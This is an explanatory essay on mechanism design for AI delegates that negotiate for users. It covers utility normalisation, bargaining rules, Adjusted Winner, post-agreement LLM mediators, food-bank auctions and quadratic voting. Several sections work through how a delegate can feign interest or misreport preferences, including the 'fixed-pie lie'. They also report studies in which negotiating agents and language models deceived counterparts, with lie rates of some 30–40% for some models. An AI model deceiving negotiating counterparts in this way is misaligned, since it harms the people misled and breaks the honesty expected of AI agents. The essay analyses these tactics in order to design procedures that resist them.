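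They also argue for replacing the range with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose Tom and Mara are choosing a colour for the shutters:

| | Blue | Green | White | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

On these scales, blue wins by 12 points to 10. But Mara's ratings are more spread out than Tom's, with a standard deviation of 5 compared with his 3.84. Multiplying Tom's ratings by 1.3 gives them the same spread as Mara's, and red then wins by 13.0 to 12.6.

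The aim is to give everyone an equal say. Someone who rates all the options the same has no influence on which option wins, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a person's say by the distance between their ratings and the nearest set of equal ratings. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal say means equal variance. But if distance means the largest gap on any one option, the same argument supports equalizing the range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure, and they also rely on an argument from voting power.

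Most of their article is about uncertainty between moral theories, where there is a striking case against range normalisation. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory that covers outcomes as bad as ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalisation counts a lie under the second theory as being as bad as those ten billion lives under the first, so this person must not lie to a murderer to save their family. Preferences about porch colours are rarely so extreme. Variance normalisation also has a weakness for delegates, because adding several near-copies of one colour changes everyone's variance but nobody's range.

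The third scale measures utility in just noticeable differences, using evidence from outside the list of options. For example, people can't taste one grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, or tell one grain from two, but they can taste a spoonful. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) say that a person prefers *x* to *y* only if *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) exceeds a threshold *δ*, the just noticeable difference. Psychologists usually define this threshold as the smallest difference that someone detects 75% of the time. Dividing each person's utility by their *δ* gives everyone the same unit, as Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881.

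Argenziano and Gilboa derive this from one axiom. If a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person does, and should be indifferent when that person can't tell the difference. This axiom implies both the addition and the weights of 1/*δ*. The results often match common moral opinion. For example, a disabled driver gets the nearest space because they notice every extra hundred metres from the car park, and a poor person notices a dollar that a rich one would not miss. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also uses Edgeworth's idea to defend comparisons between people.

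Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that this method goes wrong with wine. A connoisseur notices many steps between a good bottle and a poor one, so the connoisseur always gets the good bottle, perhaps because of a taste that only the rich can afford to develop. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that a fuller model would count the pleasure other people could get from learning about wine. The same problem could decide what happens to the cottage. If Mara notices differences of one point and Tom only differences of two, each of his points counts half as much as hers, and the sauna wins by 11.5 to 11. A delegate could try to gain its user more weight by describing the user's tastes in minute detail, and checking that description would take many repeated choices by the user.

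Willingness to pay is easier to observe. If one person would pay $100 for an object and another would pay $50, Peitler finds it reasonable to give the object to the first person, whereas range normalisation treats the two as equal. But willingness to pay depends on wealth. Suppose Mara would pay $100 for each of her points, while Tom, who earns less, would pay $50 for each of his. The sauna is then worth $1,150 to them in total and the porch $1,100, so Tom's smaller income has changed the outcome.

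Paul Samuelson called adding up money measures of welfare a "perversion". Caradonna and Raines construct a case in which two tax reforms raise the same revenue, but money totals rank them in the opposite order from totals in a genuinely common unit. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Fleurbaey and Zuber would correct for wealth by scaling utilities so that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. Still, one practical advantage of willingness to pay is that a procedure can make users pay what their delegates claim.

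### A bargaining rule on the 0-to-1 scale

Peitler's *Rational Bargaining*, dated 2024 and placed on a public archive in September 2026, proposes the relative utilitarian solution as a rival to Nash's rule. It sets each user's value of no deal at 0 and of their best possible deal at 1, then picks the deal with the largest total. In symbols, it maximises the sum of *u*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ is user *i*'s gain over no deal and *m*ᵢ is the most they could gain. If no deal means doing nothing, it chooses the porch. Nash's rule also chooses the porch, because the product of the gains is 56 for the porch, 30 for the sauna and 20 for the jetty.

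Six axioms lead to this rule. Two of them, efficiency and scale invariance, are also Nash's, and another two are weaker versions of his symmetry and independence. The symmetry axiom requires that if the two sides' positions are interchangeable, swapping them leaves the set of chosen deals the same. The independence axiom requires that removing unchosen deals makes no difference as long as each side's best deal remains. The last two axioms concern lotteries. Any deal the rule chooses when lotteries are unavailable must remain a choice when they are allowed, and if the rule chooses two deals, it must also choose every lottery between them.

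The argument that these produce a sum starts with a symmetric problem in which the only efficient deals give the two sides (1, *x*) and (*x*, 1). By symmetry, the rule must choose both. If lotteries are allowed, the rule still chooses both deals, along with every mixture of them, which means every point where the two utilities add up to 1 + *x*. Once each side's utilities are rescaled so that its best deal is worth 1, any other problem whose largest total is 1 + *x* fits inside this one. After the extra deals are removed, the rule must choose the remaining deals with the largest total.

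The argument depends mostly on the lottery axioms, which exclude Nash's rule. When two people want one indivisible object, Nash's rule selects a coin toss. Peitler imagines a coin toss that destroys the object with probability *c* before anyone wins it. Nash's rule would still rank this toss above giving the object directly to one person, even if *c* were 99%. That seems a lot to give up for equal chances. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. This is weaker support, since arbitrators usually rule on who is in the right, which is not at issue in the cottage case.

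Peitler's own rule has problems with dividing money. If Tom and Mara both value dollars linearly, every way of dividing the neighbour's $100 has the same total, so under the rule, giving all of it to Tom is as good as an equal split. If Mara has the square-root curve and Tom doesn't, she gets only $25, compared with $33.33 under Nash's rule.

### Two delegates fill in the numbers

So far both delegates have reported honestly. Suppose Mara's delegate instead gives the sauna 10 and everything else 0. If Tom's delegate stays honest, the sauna has 13 points, the jetty 10 and the porch 8, and Mara gets her favourite. Tom's delegate can do the same for the jetty. If both do it, the sauna and the jetty tie on 10 and a coin toss decides. The table gives the true value of each result to Mara, then to Tom.

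| | Tom's delegate is honest | Tom's delegate backs only the jetty |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's delegate is honest | Porch: 7, 8 | Jetty: 2, 10 |
| Mara's delegate backs only the sauna | Sauna: 10, 3 | Coin toss: 6, 6.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Backing only the sauna gets Mara 10 instead of 7 if Tom's delegate is honest, and 6 instead of 2 if it isn't. Tom gains in the same way, getting 10 instead of 8 if Mara's delegate is honest, and 6.5 instead of 3 if it isn't. Yet the coin toss is worse for both of them than the porch. We can see this without comparing one person's intensities with the other's, because each of them loses on their own scale.

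Normalisation doesn't help. Range normalisation would have undone the change if Mara's delegate had multiplied her ratings by ten, but it leaves a report of 10, 0, 0 and 0 as it is, because that report already runs from the bottom of the scale to the top. Variance normalisation shrinks the 10 to about 9.1 relative to an honest report, and the sauna still wins with 12.1 points. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that, in general, every normalisation that leads to efficient outcomes is open to lying, unless it makes one party a dictator.

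The harmful part of the lie is the zero for the porch. Suppose each delegate gives 10 to its user's favourite and also 10 to the porch, the compromise. These reports are exaggerated too, but the porch wins with 20 points, and neither delegate can get a better result for its user by changing only its own report. If Mara's delegate backed only the sauna again, all three improvements would tie on 10, and a random draw would be worth 6.33 to her on average, less than the 7 she gets from the porch.

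Delegates can't rely on ending up there, because a delegate facing an honest counterpart can do better for its user by damping. Suppose Mara's delegate expects Tom's either to be honest or to give both the jetty and the porch 10. If the chance of honesty is above 18%, backing only the sauna gives Mara the better expected result.

Peitler designed a procedure that penalizes inflated claims. Each delegate proposes an option and states what that option is worth to each user, as a fraction of the user's best outcome. An honest proposal for the porch would state 0.7 for Mara and 0.8 for Tom. If the two proposals are identical, the option goes ahead. If their totals differ, the delegates take turns accepting or rejecting the proposal with the larger total, starting with the delegate that did not make it. A delegate that rejects the proposal enters a lottery, in which it may pick any option with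 a probability equal to the fraction the proposal stated for its user, and otherwise there is no deal.

Suppose Tom's delegate proposes the porch and honestly reports a total of 1.5, while Mara's delegate proposes the sauna and says it is worth 1 to her and 0.6 to Tom. The sauna has the larger total, so the test applies to it. Tom's delegate rejects the sauna because it is actually worth 0.3 to him, and rejecting it gives him a 60% chance of the jetty. Mara values the jetty at 0.2, so a 60% chance of it is worth 0.12 to her, whereas the porch would have been worth 0.7.

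The procedure has limits even in theory. Peitler proves that no procedure can deliver exactly the outcomes that the relative utilitarian rule allows, because some of them leave one side with nothing, so this one delivers only those that benefit everyone. It also assumes that all the participants know each other's utilities, and a small mistake can cause a large loss. Suppose both delegates propose the porch, but Tom's wrongly believes that it is worth 0.7 to him instead of 0.8. The two proposals then don't match, and the accurate one, from Mara's delegate, is tested because it has the larger total. Tom's delegate rejects it for a lottery that it believes is better for Tom, an 80% chance of the jetty. Tom loses nothing on average, but the value to Mara falls from 0.7 to 0.16.

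## Trading across several issues when each side can feign interest

The boat money and the choice of an improvement each involved a single issue. When a negotiation covers several issues, both sides can gain by giving way on the issues that matter less to them.

Suppose Mara's issue weights are 75 points for the August week and 25 for the roof bill, while Tom's are the reverse. If the delegates split both issues down the middle, each user gets 50 points. If Mara takes the whole week and pays the whole bill, each gets 75. They each gain the extra 25 points only because their weights differ. With identical weights, every point Mara gained would be a point Tom lost.

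The delegates can find this trade by telling each other the weights, but this gives Mara's delegate a chance to misreport hers. Suppose it hears Tom's weights first and claims that Mara's are the same, 25 on the week and 75 on the bill. Trading now seems pointless, and a fair deal seems to be 50 points each. Mara's delegate proposes that she take the week and pay two thirds of the bill, with Tom paying the rest. By her stated weights, the week is worth 25 points and the saving on the bill another 25. By her real weights, the deal is worth 83.3 points. Tom gets 50 points instead of 75 and has no obvious reason to complain.

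Feigning interest in the bill gives Mara's delegate something to concede. Agreeing to pay most of the bill then looks like a large sacrifice, and the week looks like modest compensation.

### The misrepresentation game

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out how to choose such a lie. The liar picks the false weights that bring it the most value by its true preferences, while the deal still looks fair and efficient to the other side. Here, a deal is fair when it makes the two sides' apparent gains as equal as possible.

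To simplify the problem, they assume that each side only ranks the issues. With five issues, the most important counts for 5 points, the next for 4, and so on down to 1. Let *a*ᵢ be the liar's true weights, *f*ᵢ the false ones and *b*ᵢ the other side's. The liar receives a share *x*ᵢ of each issue and the other side receives *y*ᵢ. The calculation has two levels:

- For each false ranking, find the shares that maximise Σ*f*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, without letting this total exceed the other side's Σ*b*ᵢ*y*ᵢ.
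- Among the resulting deals, pick the one with the highest true value to the liar, Σ*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

When all the issues are the same size, the best lie is to claim the other side's ranking as your own, which Gratch and colleagues call the fixed-pie lie. Suppose the liar ranks pears above bananas above apples, and the other side ranks them the opposite way. An honest pair would each take their favourite fruit and split the bananas equally, for 4 points each. The liar instead claims to like apples best, offers the other side all of them, and keeps the bananas and pears. Both sides seem to get 3 points, but the liar actually gets 5.

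The lie works because identical weights make every division look efficient. Any bundle worth half the points then looks fair, so the liar can pick the one it actually prefers. Gratch and colleagues compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 pairs of rankings over five issues. When the issues were divisible, the liar did better than it would have by being honest unless the two rankings really were identical, and the victim always got exactly half of their own points.

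The liar usually has to learn the other side's ranking first. The method asks simple comparisons, such as whether someone prefers apples to oranges, because people can answer them easily. It chooses each question to reduce the maximum the liar could lose by guessing wrong. But people expect information in return, and a false answer commits the liar. A liar that claims to love apples and then learns that the other side hates them has to take the apples or admit the lie.

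Gratch and colleagues simulated a negotiation in which the two sides ranked five issues in opposite order. They compared honesty with echoing the other side's preferences ("I like apples better too") and with volunteering the information that would help the other side least. Both strategies beat honesty when only a few questions had been asked, and echoing did best once the other side's ranking was fully known. Honesty did best at some points in between.

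They also tested the lie on 75 people recruited online, who read a conversation about dividing a basket of fruit and then judged the other party's offer. Everyone saw the same offer, but the other party's statements varied.

| What the other party said about its preferences | Accepted the offer | Fairness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to share the participant's preferences | 88% | 3.73 |
| Told the truth | 58% | 2.81 |
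| Asked questions but revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 |

As in Roth and Malouf's experiments with chips and lottery tickets, people judged the offer partly by what they thought the other side was getting. But the truthful party made the same greedy offer as the liar, so the experiment shows only that lying can disguise a lopsided deal. It does not show that a liar does better than an honest negotiator who proposes a fair trade. The participants also had no money at stake and could not make a counteroffer.

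A counteroffer could have exposed the lie. Gratch and colleagues suggest proposing the same deal with the roles reversed. Tom's delegate could propose that Tom take the week and pay two thirds of the bill, with Mara paying the rest. By the weights Mara's delegate claimed, this deal is worth 50 points to her, the same as the one her delegate proposed. By her real weights, it is worth only 16.7. Tom gets 50 points either way, so he loses nothing by testing her claim, while Mara's delegate has to accept a much worse deal or explain why she suddenly cares so much about the week.

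Software agents learned a version of this tactic years before modern language models. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small neural networks on 5,808 conversations in which people divided books, hats and balls. They then improved the agents through practice negotiations and by having them simulate how a conversation might continue after each possible message. In one conversation with a human, the agent valued only the two hats but first asked for everything except the ball. It then gave up the books, which were worth nothing to it, and left with both hats, scoring a perfect 10 to the human's 6.

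The agents feigned interest without being told to. They also bargained stubbornly, and people often walked away. The agents that used both improvements averaged 8.0 points in completed deals with humans, compared with 6.2 for agents that had only learned to imitate people. But they completed only 57% of their negotiations, while the imitators completed 77%. When failed negotiations are counted as zero, the averages were 4.6 and 4.7, so the tougher bargaining gained nothing overall.

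Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, gave the same task to older language models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1. When not told to deceive, the models misled their counterparts less in this task than in three others, mostly because they negotiated poorly and answered literally. They deceived much more when told to.

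### Adjusted Winner

The two sides could give their weights to a neutral procedure instead of haggling. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed one called Adjusted Winner and proposed it for uses such as divorce settlements. Each side divides 100 points among the items, and the fixed total stops a delegate from calling everything essential.

Suppose Anna and Ben are divorcing and have these true weights:

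| | House | Car | Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Ben | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The procedure first gives each item to whoever put more points on it. Anna gets the house and the car, worth 90 points to her, and Ben gets the art, worth 30 to him. Anna then has to hand things over until their totals are equal, starting with the item for which the ratio of her points to Ben's is lowest. That is the house, at 1.2, compared with 1.5 for the car. If she keeps a fraction *x* of the house, the totals are equal when

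60*x* + 30 = 30 + 50(1 − *x*)

This gives *x* = 5/11, so Anna keeps the car and about 45% of the house, perhaps as a share of the sale price. Each of them gets 57.3 points.

*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) proves that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that always gives an efficient division with equal totals while splitting at most one item. A side that reports honestly is also guaranteed at least 50 points, whatever the other side reports. This is because Adjusted Winner always gives each side at least as many of its own reported points as it would get from half of every item, which is 50.

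Now suppose Anna knows Ben's points and reports 51, 21 and 28. She still narrowly wins the house and the car, but she appears to care much less about them, so she hands over only 42% of the house instead of 55%. Each of them gets 50.8 points according to the reports, but Anna gets 65.0 by her real weights. Ben's 50.8 is 6.5 points less than he would have had if she had been honest. Anna's report is almost the fixed-pie lie, adjusted slightly so that she wins the house and the car.

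The adjustments are risky if Anna has guessed Ben's points wrongly. Suppose his true points are 55, 25 and 20, and Anna still reports 51, 21 and 28. Ben wins the house and the car, and Anna wins the art, which she hardly wants. Ben then hands over 49% of the house to equalise the totals, giving each of them 53.0 reported points. By her true preferences, Anna gets only 39.4 points, when she would have got 53.5 by reporting honestly.

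Anna's guess was off by only 5 points on the house, 5 on the car and 10 on the art. If she thinks these are the only two possibilities for Ben's points, she must be more than 64% sure of the first for lying to have the higher expected value.

Ben can play the same trick. With his original points, his version of the lie is to report 59, 29 and 12. This table gives their true totals, Anna's first:

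| | Ben is honest | Ben imitates Anna's points |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is honest | 57.3, 57.3 | 50.7, 62.8 |
| Anna imitates Ben's points | 65.0, 50.8 | 42.7, 42.7 |

If both lie, Ben wins the house and the car and Anna wins the art, so each starts with the wrong items. Each gets 55.8 points by their reported preferences but only 42.7 by their true ones, which is less than if they had split everything in half.

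Unlike when choosing a cottage improvement, lying helps here only if the other side is honest. If Anna expects Ben to lie, her best choice in the table is to tell the truth, which gives her 50.7.

Aziz and colleagues found the same pattern in general. Sometimes, whatever the two sides report, at least one could gain by changing its report. But there is always a pair of reports in which one side is honest, the other nearly copies it, and neither could gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing. If one side may also choose how to break ties, there are pairs from which neither side can gain at all by changing its report. These pairs are efficient by the true weights and preserve at least three quarters of the total value that honesty would give. These results assume that both sides know each other's weights, and Aziz and colleagues leave the case of incomplete knowledge to future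 work.

### Do language models use what they know?

To tell the fixed-pie lie, a delegate has to learn the other side's priorities and then use them to get better terms for its user. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested the second step by telling agents the other side's priorities directly.

Two agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, model, delivery date and warranty. The researchers randomly set how much weight each agent gave each term. They ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions: neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller, or both had a summary of the other side's priorities. They prompted informed agents to use the summary to get as much as possible for themselves. The scores below run from 0 for the worst acceptable deal to 1 for the agent's ideal deal.

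| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is well outside the margin of error, but the seller's loss is less certain. The scores seem to cover only completed deals. If so, counting failed negotiations as zero would keep the buyer's score at about 0.56, while the seller's would drop from 0.39 to 0.31. Either way, there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

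The agents' written reasoning often identified the other side's priorities correctly, sometimes before the first offer. But sellers tended to use this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for enough in return. When the two sides wanted different car models or interiors, the buyer usually got its choice, and the seller did not get a noticeably higher price as compensation. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much the agents cared about price.

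Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents, before each offer, to name something to concede and something to demand in return. This made individual offers tidier but did not make the deals more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

The general prompt may have encouraged the sellers to be generous, because it stressed that reaching a deal was important and that nearly any deal was better than none. The experiment also tested how agents use true information, and nobody asked them to feign interest. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, informing only the seller again helped the buyer, who gained 0.070, while the seller lost 0.016. Both models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

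Stronger models can be good at finding trades. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had pairs of business school students negotiate a job offer with several terms, and had pairs of identical models do the same. The students captured 87% of the possible joint gains on average and GPT-5 captured 96%. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also beat the students, but Claude Opus 4.5 captured only 80%. Extra software that helped the models track the other side's preferences and plan ahead raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90%.

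A model that finds joint gains with a copy of itself may not be able to exploit a different counterpart. Still, some of these models misled their counterparts fairly often. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but much lower for xAI's models.

Other recent work also finds that lying and bargaining well are different skills. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested models from several families and concluded that they did not exploit private information as game theory predicts. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation that involved a false claim about costs. The seller, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent, rejected a price that would have left it 3.6 points better off, and the sale fell through. Claude Sonnet 5 agents also sometimes tried to accept offers that would have lost them money, even though they knew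 their own values and costs. A user whose delegate bargains like this might lose more from its mistakes than from the other side's lies.

### A neutral model that hears both sides

Two sides that are afraid to reveal their priorities to each other could reveal them to a third party instead. Howard Raiffa suggested in 1985 that a neutral expert could try to improve a deal after both sides have signed it. The expert talks to each side privately and proposes a new deal, which replaces the original only if both accept.

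Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this idea with GPT-4.1 as the expert. An information fiduciary receives private information and has a duty not to use it against the person who gave it. They randomly assigned 344 people to two conditions and had them negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business.

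In the control group, the agreement was final. In the treatment group, the model interviewed each side separately for three minutes after they had agreed. It saw the two sides' conversation but not their confidential instructions, although they could tell it whatever they liked. It then wrote a new agreement for both to accept or reject.

Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the final deal was 5.64 in the treatment group and 4.90 in the control group. Fairness ratings averaged 5.55 and 4.84.

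The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It mainly added terms that people had not discussed, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Every proposal contained such terms, compared with 16% of the treatment group's own agreements.

This acceptance rate is much higher than earlier software achieved. Yang and Nyarko describe a 2016 study of the Inspire system, in which 163 pairs reached an inefficient deal and only 21 of them improved it. Inspire calculated improvements from preferences that people had stated before negotiating, and people had to reopen talks to get the benefit. The language model asked for up-to-date preferences and wrote the new deal itself.

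It is less clear how much the new deals were worth. Yang and Nyarko treat acceptance as evidence that the proposals made at least one side better off and neither worse off, but they did not score the deals. The control group had no interview, so people in the treatment group may have been happier partly because they received attention and an offer described as a "win-win".

Yang and Nyarko also explain why people might be more open after signing. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, revealing the deadline can speed up the transfer and can't raise the price unless the buyer agrees. They cite an experiment in which suppliers knew which location a buyer preferred. Before an auction, 42% of bidders recommended that location, but 94% of winning suppliers did afterwards, when the information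 could no longer lower their price.

This argument relies more on the signed price and the veto than on confidentiality. Confidentiality removes each side's fear that the other will exploit what it discloses, but each side still has a reason to exaggerate if the neutral party uses the reports to decide who gets what.

Suppose Tom and Mara have agreed on a price for the August week, and a neutral model asks about adding a night. The night is worth $100 to Mara and would cost Tom $20 in inconvenience. A model that splits the gain equally would have Mara pay $60, leaving each of them $40 better off. If only Mara's delegate lies, saying the night is worth $50 to her, the price falls to $35 and her gain rises to $65. If only Tom's delegate lies, saying the night would cost him $70, the price rises to $85 and his gain rises to $65. If both delegates tell these lies, the night seems to cost Tom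 more than it is worth to Mara, so the model proposes nothing and they lose the combined $80 gain.

The veto protects what each side got in the signed deal, but not its share of the improvement. Yang and Nyarko themselves raise a similar objection, that the second stage could be just another negotiation with the signed deal as the disagreement point. Their participants had little reason to lie in this way, because the model hardly ever changed the price and the instructions said that both sides could earn a full bonus from the same agreement.

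Confidentiality can still make some lies harder. Anna's profitable lie under Adjusted Winner depended on knowing Ben's points, and sealed reports would have forced her to guess. But Mara's delegate can claim that an extra night is worth only $50 without knowing anything about Tom. An experiment could measure how often people or their delegates lie this way by giving them scored payoffs and telling them that the neutral model will set a price based on their reports.

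## Food banks bidding with a fixed budget

Adjusted Winner gives each side 100 points to spend in a single negotiation. A budget can also cover a long series of decisions, so that a strong claim now leaves less to spend later. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to 210 regional food banks in the United States, has worked this way since 2005. Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

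Before 2005, Feeding America allocated food by queue. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had already received relative to its Goal Factor, which is roughly the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload, and a refused load still counted as food received. This was fair in pounds, since a food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor got about 1% more food. But the queue treated a pound of potatoes like a pound of cereal. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' stock and knew little about the rest, so it could offer potatoes to an Idaho food bank that already had a warehouse full of them.

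The Choice system uses an invented currency called shares, which can only buy food in the system. Each food bank's budget is proportional to its Goal Factor. Charging money would have shown what each food bank wanted most, but it would also have favoured those that were good at fundraising.

On a typical day, food banks bid for about 50 truckloads in two rounds of sealed bids. The highest bidder gets the load and pays what it bid. At midnight the charity redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again in proportion to their Goal Factors. Food banks can also save shares.

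Bids can be negative, down to −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants. About 5% of prices are negative, mostly for fresh produce and fizzy drinks. Smaller food banks can borrow shares, because a truckload of something popular may cost more than they hold. They repay the loan with at least half of the shares they receive each night. From 2008 to 2011, about 11% of winning bids used credit.

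The prices showed how far the old mix of food was from what food banks needed. Between 2005 and 2011, one pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of produce, which most food banks already had in abundance. Prendergast compared food banks that bought pricier food than average with those that bought cheaper food. The food banks that bought cheaper food got 66% more of the cheap food and 10% more of the expensive food than an equal division would have given them. The others got less of both, partly because they left some of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else.

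The supply of food also rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year, from 200–220 million a year under the queue. Food banks can sell their own surplus through the auctions, and this has added about 12 million pounds a year. Prendergast doesn't isolate what caused the rest of the increase, so the increase is weaker evidence for the auctions than the change in how food is allocated.

Shares spent on cereal can't buy pasta, so a food bank that wins cereal with a high bid has less left for other food. Suppose a load of cereal is worth as much to the Idaho food bank as anything else it could buy for 6,000 shares. Winning with a bid of 9,000 would waste 3,000 shares, while winning with a bid of 4,000 would leave it 2,000 shares better off. Food banks can therefore lose by amplifying their preferences and gain by damping them to some extent. Prendergast argued for charging the winner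 only the second-highest bid, which would have removed most of the reason to bid low, but the committee preferred to charge winners what they bid because that rule was clearer.

### A quota on saying "high"

The same idea works without auctions. Suppose Tom and Mara have repeated disputes about the cottage, and each dispute has one outright winner. For each of them, winning is worth 3 or 1 with equal chance, and losing is worth nothing. Each delegate says "high" or "low". A "high" beats a "low", and a coin toss settles ties.

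If both delegates always say "high", a coin toss decides every dispute. The average stake is 2, so each user gets 1.0 per dispute on average. If both delegates are honest, each user wins three quarters of the disputes worth 3 to them and one quarter of those worth 1, for an average of 1.25. But if only Mara's delegate always says "high", she averages 1.5 and Tom averages 0.75, so both delegates have a reason to exaggerate, as they did over the sauna and the jetty.

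With a single dispute and no payments, no procedure can beat the coin toss. By the revelation principle, if a procedure achieves a result when participants act strategically, another procedure can achieve it by asking for their preferences directly, with honesty as each participant's best reply to the others' honesty. (If delegates would double their users' numbers under the old procedure, the new one does the doubling for them.) We therefore need to consider only procedures in which the delegates honestly say "high" or "low". If "high" gave Mara a better chance of winning, her delegate would always say it. Both answers must therefore give her the same chance, and the same is true for Tom, so their average stays at 1.0.

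Now suppose each delegate must say "high" in exactly half of the disputes. Saying "high" instead of "low" raises a user's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, whatever the other delegate says. That increase is worth 1.5 when the stake is 3 and 0.5 when it is 1, so a delegate does best by saying "high" in the disputes that matter most to its user.

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved a general version of this result in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). People face many copies of the same decision, and their preferences vary independently across copies. They report their preferences for each copy, but must make each possible report as often as that preference is expected to occur. As the number of copies grows, the outcomes approach those of whichever efficient rule the designer chose. The paper's definition of approximate honesty limits how many lies a participant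 may tell. In a later comment, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) showed that this limit was too strict, but that the theorem holds with a looser one.

The procedure doesn't require money or comparisons of how strongly different people feel. When Mara's delegate says "high", it means only that this dispute matters more to her than her other disputes. Jackson and Sonnenschein also apply the method to a buyer and a seller, for whom the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out full efficiency in a single sale.

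The catch is that real stakes rarely match the quota exactly. In a summer when everything matters to Mara, her delegate still has to say "low" half the time. If the delegates are as honest as the quota allows, the averages are:

| Number of disputes | Average value per dispute |
|---|---|
| 1, settled by a coin toss | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 1.23 |
| No limit | 1.25 |

Two disputes are enough to get half of the possible gain, but the rest comes slowly. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of decisions. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined procedure for buyers and sellers, under which losses shrink exponentially.

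When disputes arrive one at a time, a delegate that has saved a "high" for the last dispute of the year has to use it there, even if its user hardly cares. The food banks largely avoid this problem because their auctions have no known end and more food arrives every day.

### Bonus votes and quadratic votes

Voting can use a budget too. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, which people can save from one decision and use in another. In a simple version, everyone gets one regular vote in each of several contests, plus one bonus vote to use in any of them. A minority can then win a contest it cares about strongly if the majority is nearly indifferent to it.

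*An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, reports a laboratory test in which people didn't find the strategies that theory recommends, but cast more votes when they cared more. The results were almost as efficient as theory predicted. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, by Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), simulated elections from survey answers. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest, and its wins raised total welfare 85–95% of the time.

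Quadratic voting makes each further vote on the same question more expensive. Casting *v* votes costs

*v*² credits

With 25 credits, a person could cast one vote on each of 25 questions or five votes on a single question. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, explain why *v* votes should cost *v*² credits. Suppose a voter values winning at *V* credits, and each extra vote has a chance *p* of changing the result. Buying *v* votes gains the voter *pVv* − *v*² credits on average, which is highest at *v* = *pV*/2. If *p* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with the larger total intensity wins.

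Other powers distort the result. The table below gives the votes, in relative units, when one voter opposes three others who each value their side at 1.

| Cost of *v* votes | Lone voter's value is 5 | Lone voter's value is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *v* to the power 1.5 | 25 to 3, lone voter wins | 4 to 3, lone voter wins |
| *v*² | 5 to 3, lone voter wins | 2 to 3, lone voter loses |
| *v*³ | 2.2 to 3, lone voter loses | 1.4 to 3, lone voter loses |

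Only the square gives the right result in both columns. As the power falls towards 1, whoever cares most ends up deciding everything. As the power rises, everyone ends up buying about the same number of votes, as in an ordinary election.

The assumption that *p* is the same for everyone is reasonable in a large electorate. According to Lalley and Weyl, the welfare loss generally shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* as the number of voters *N* grows, and losses were only small in simulations of smaller groups. The assumption is much harder to defend for Tom and Mara, because one more vote may be certain to change the result or certain not to.

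In 2019 the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to choose which bills to fund. More than 100 bills, costing over $120 million, were competing for $40 million. The year before, each member had cast 15 votes for 15 different bills, and many bills had roughly tied. The Colorado Sun (2019) reports that the new method produced a much clearer ranking, with a bill on equal pay for women at the top.

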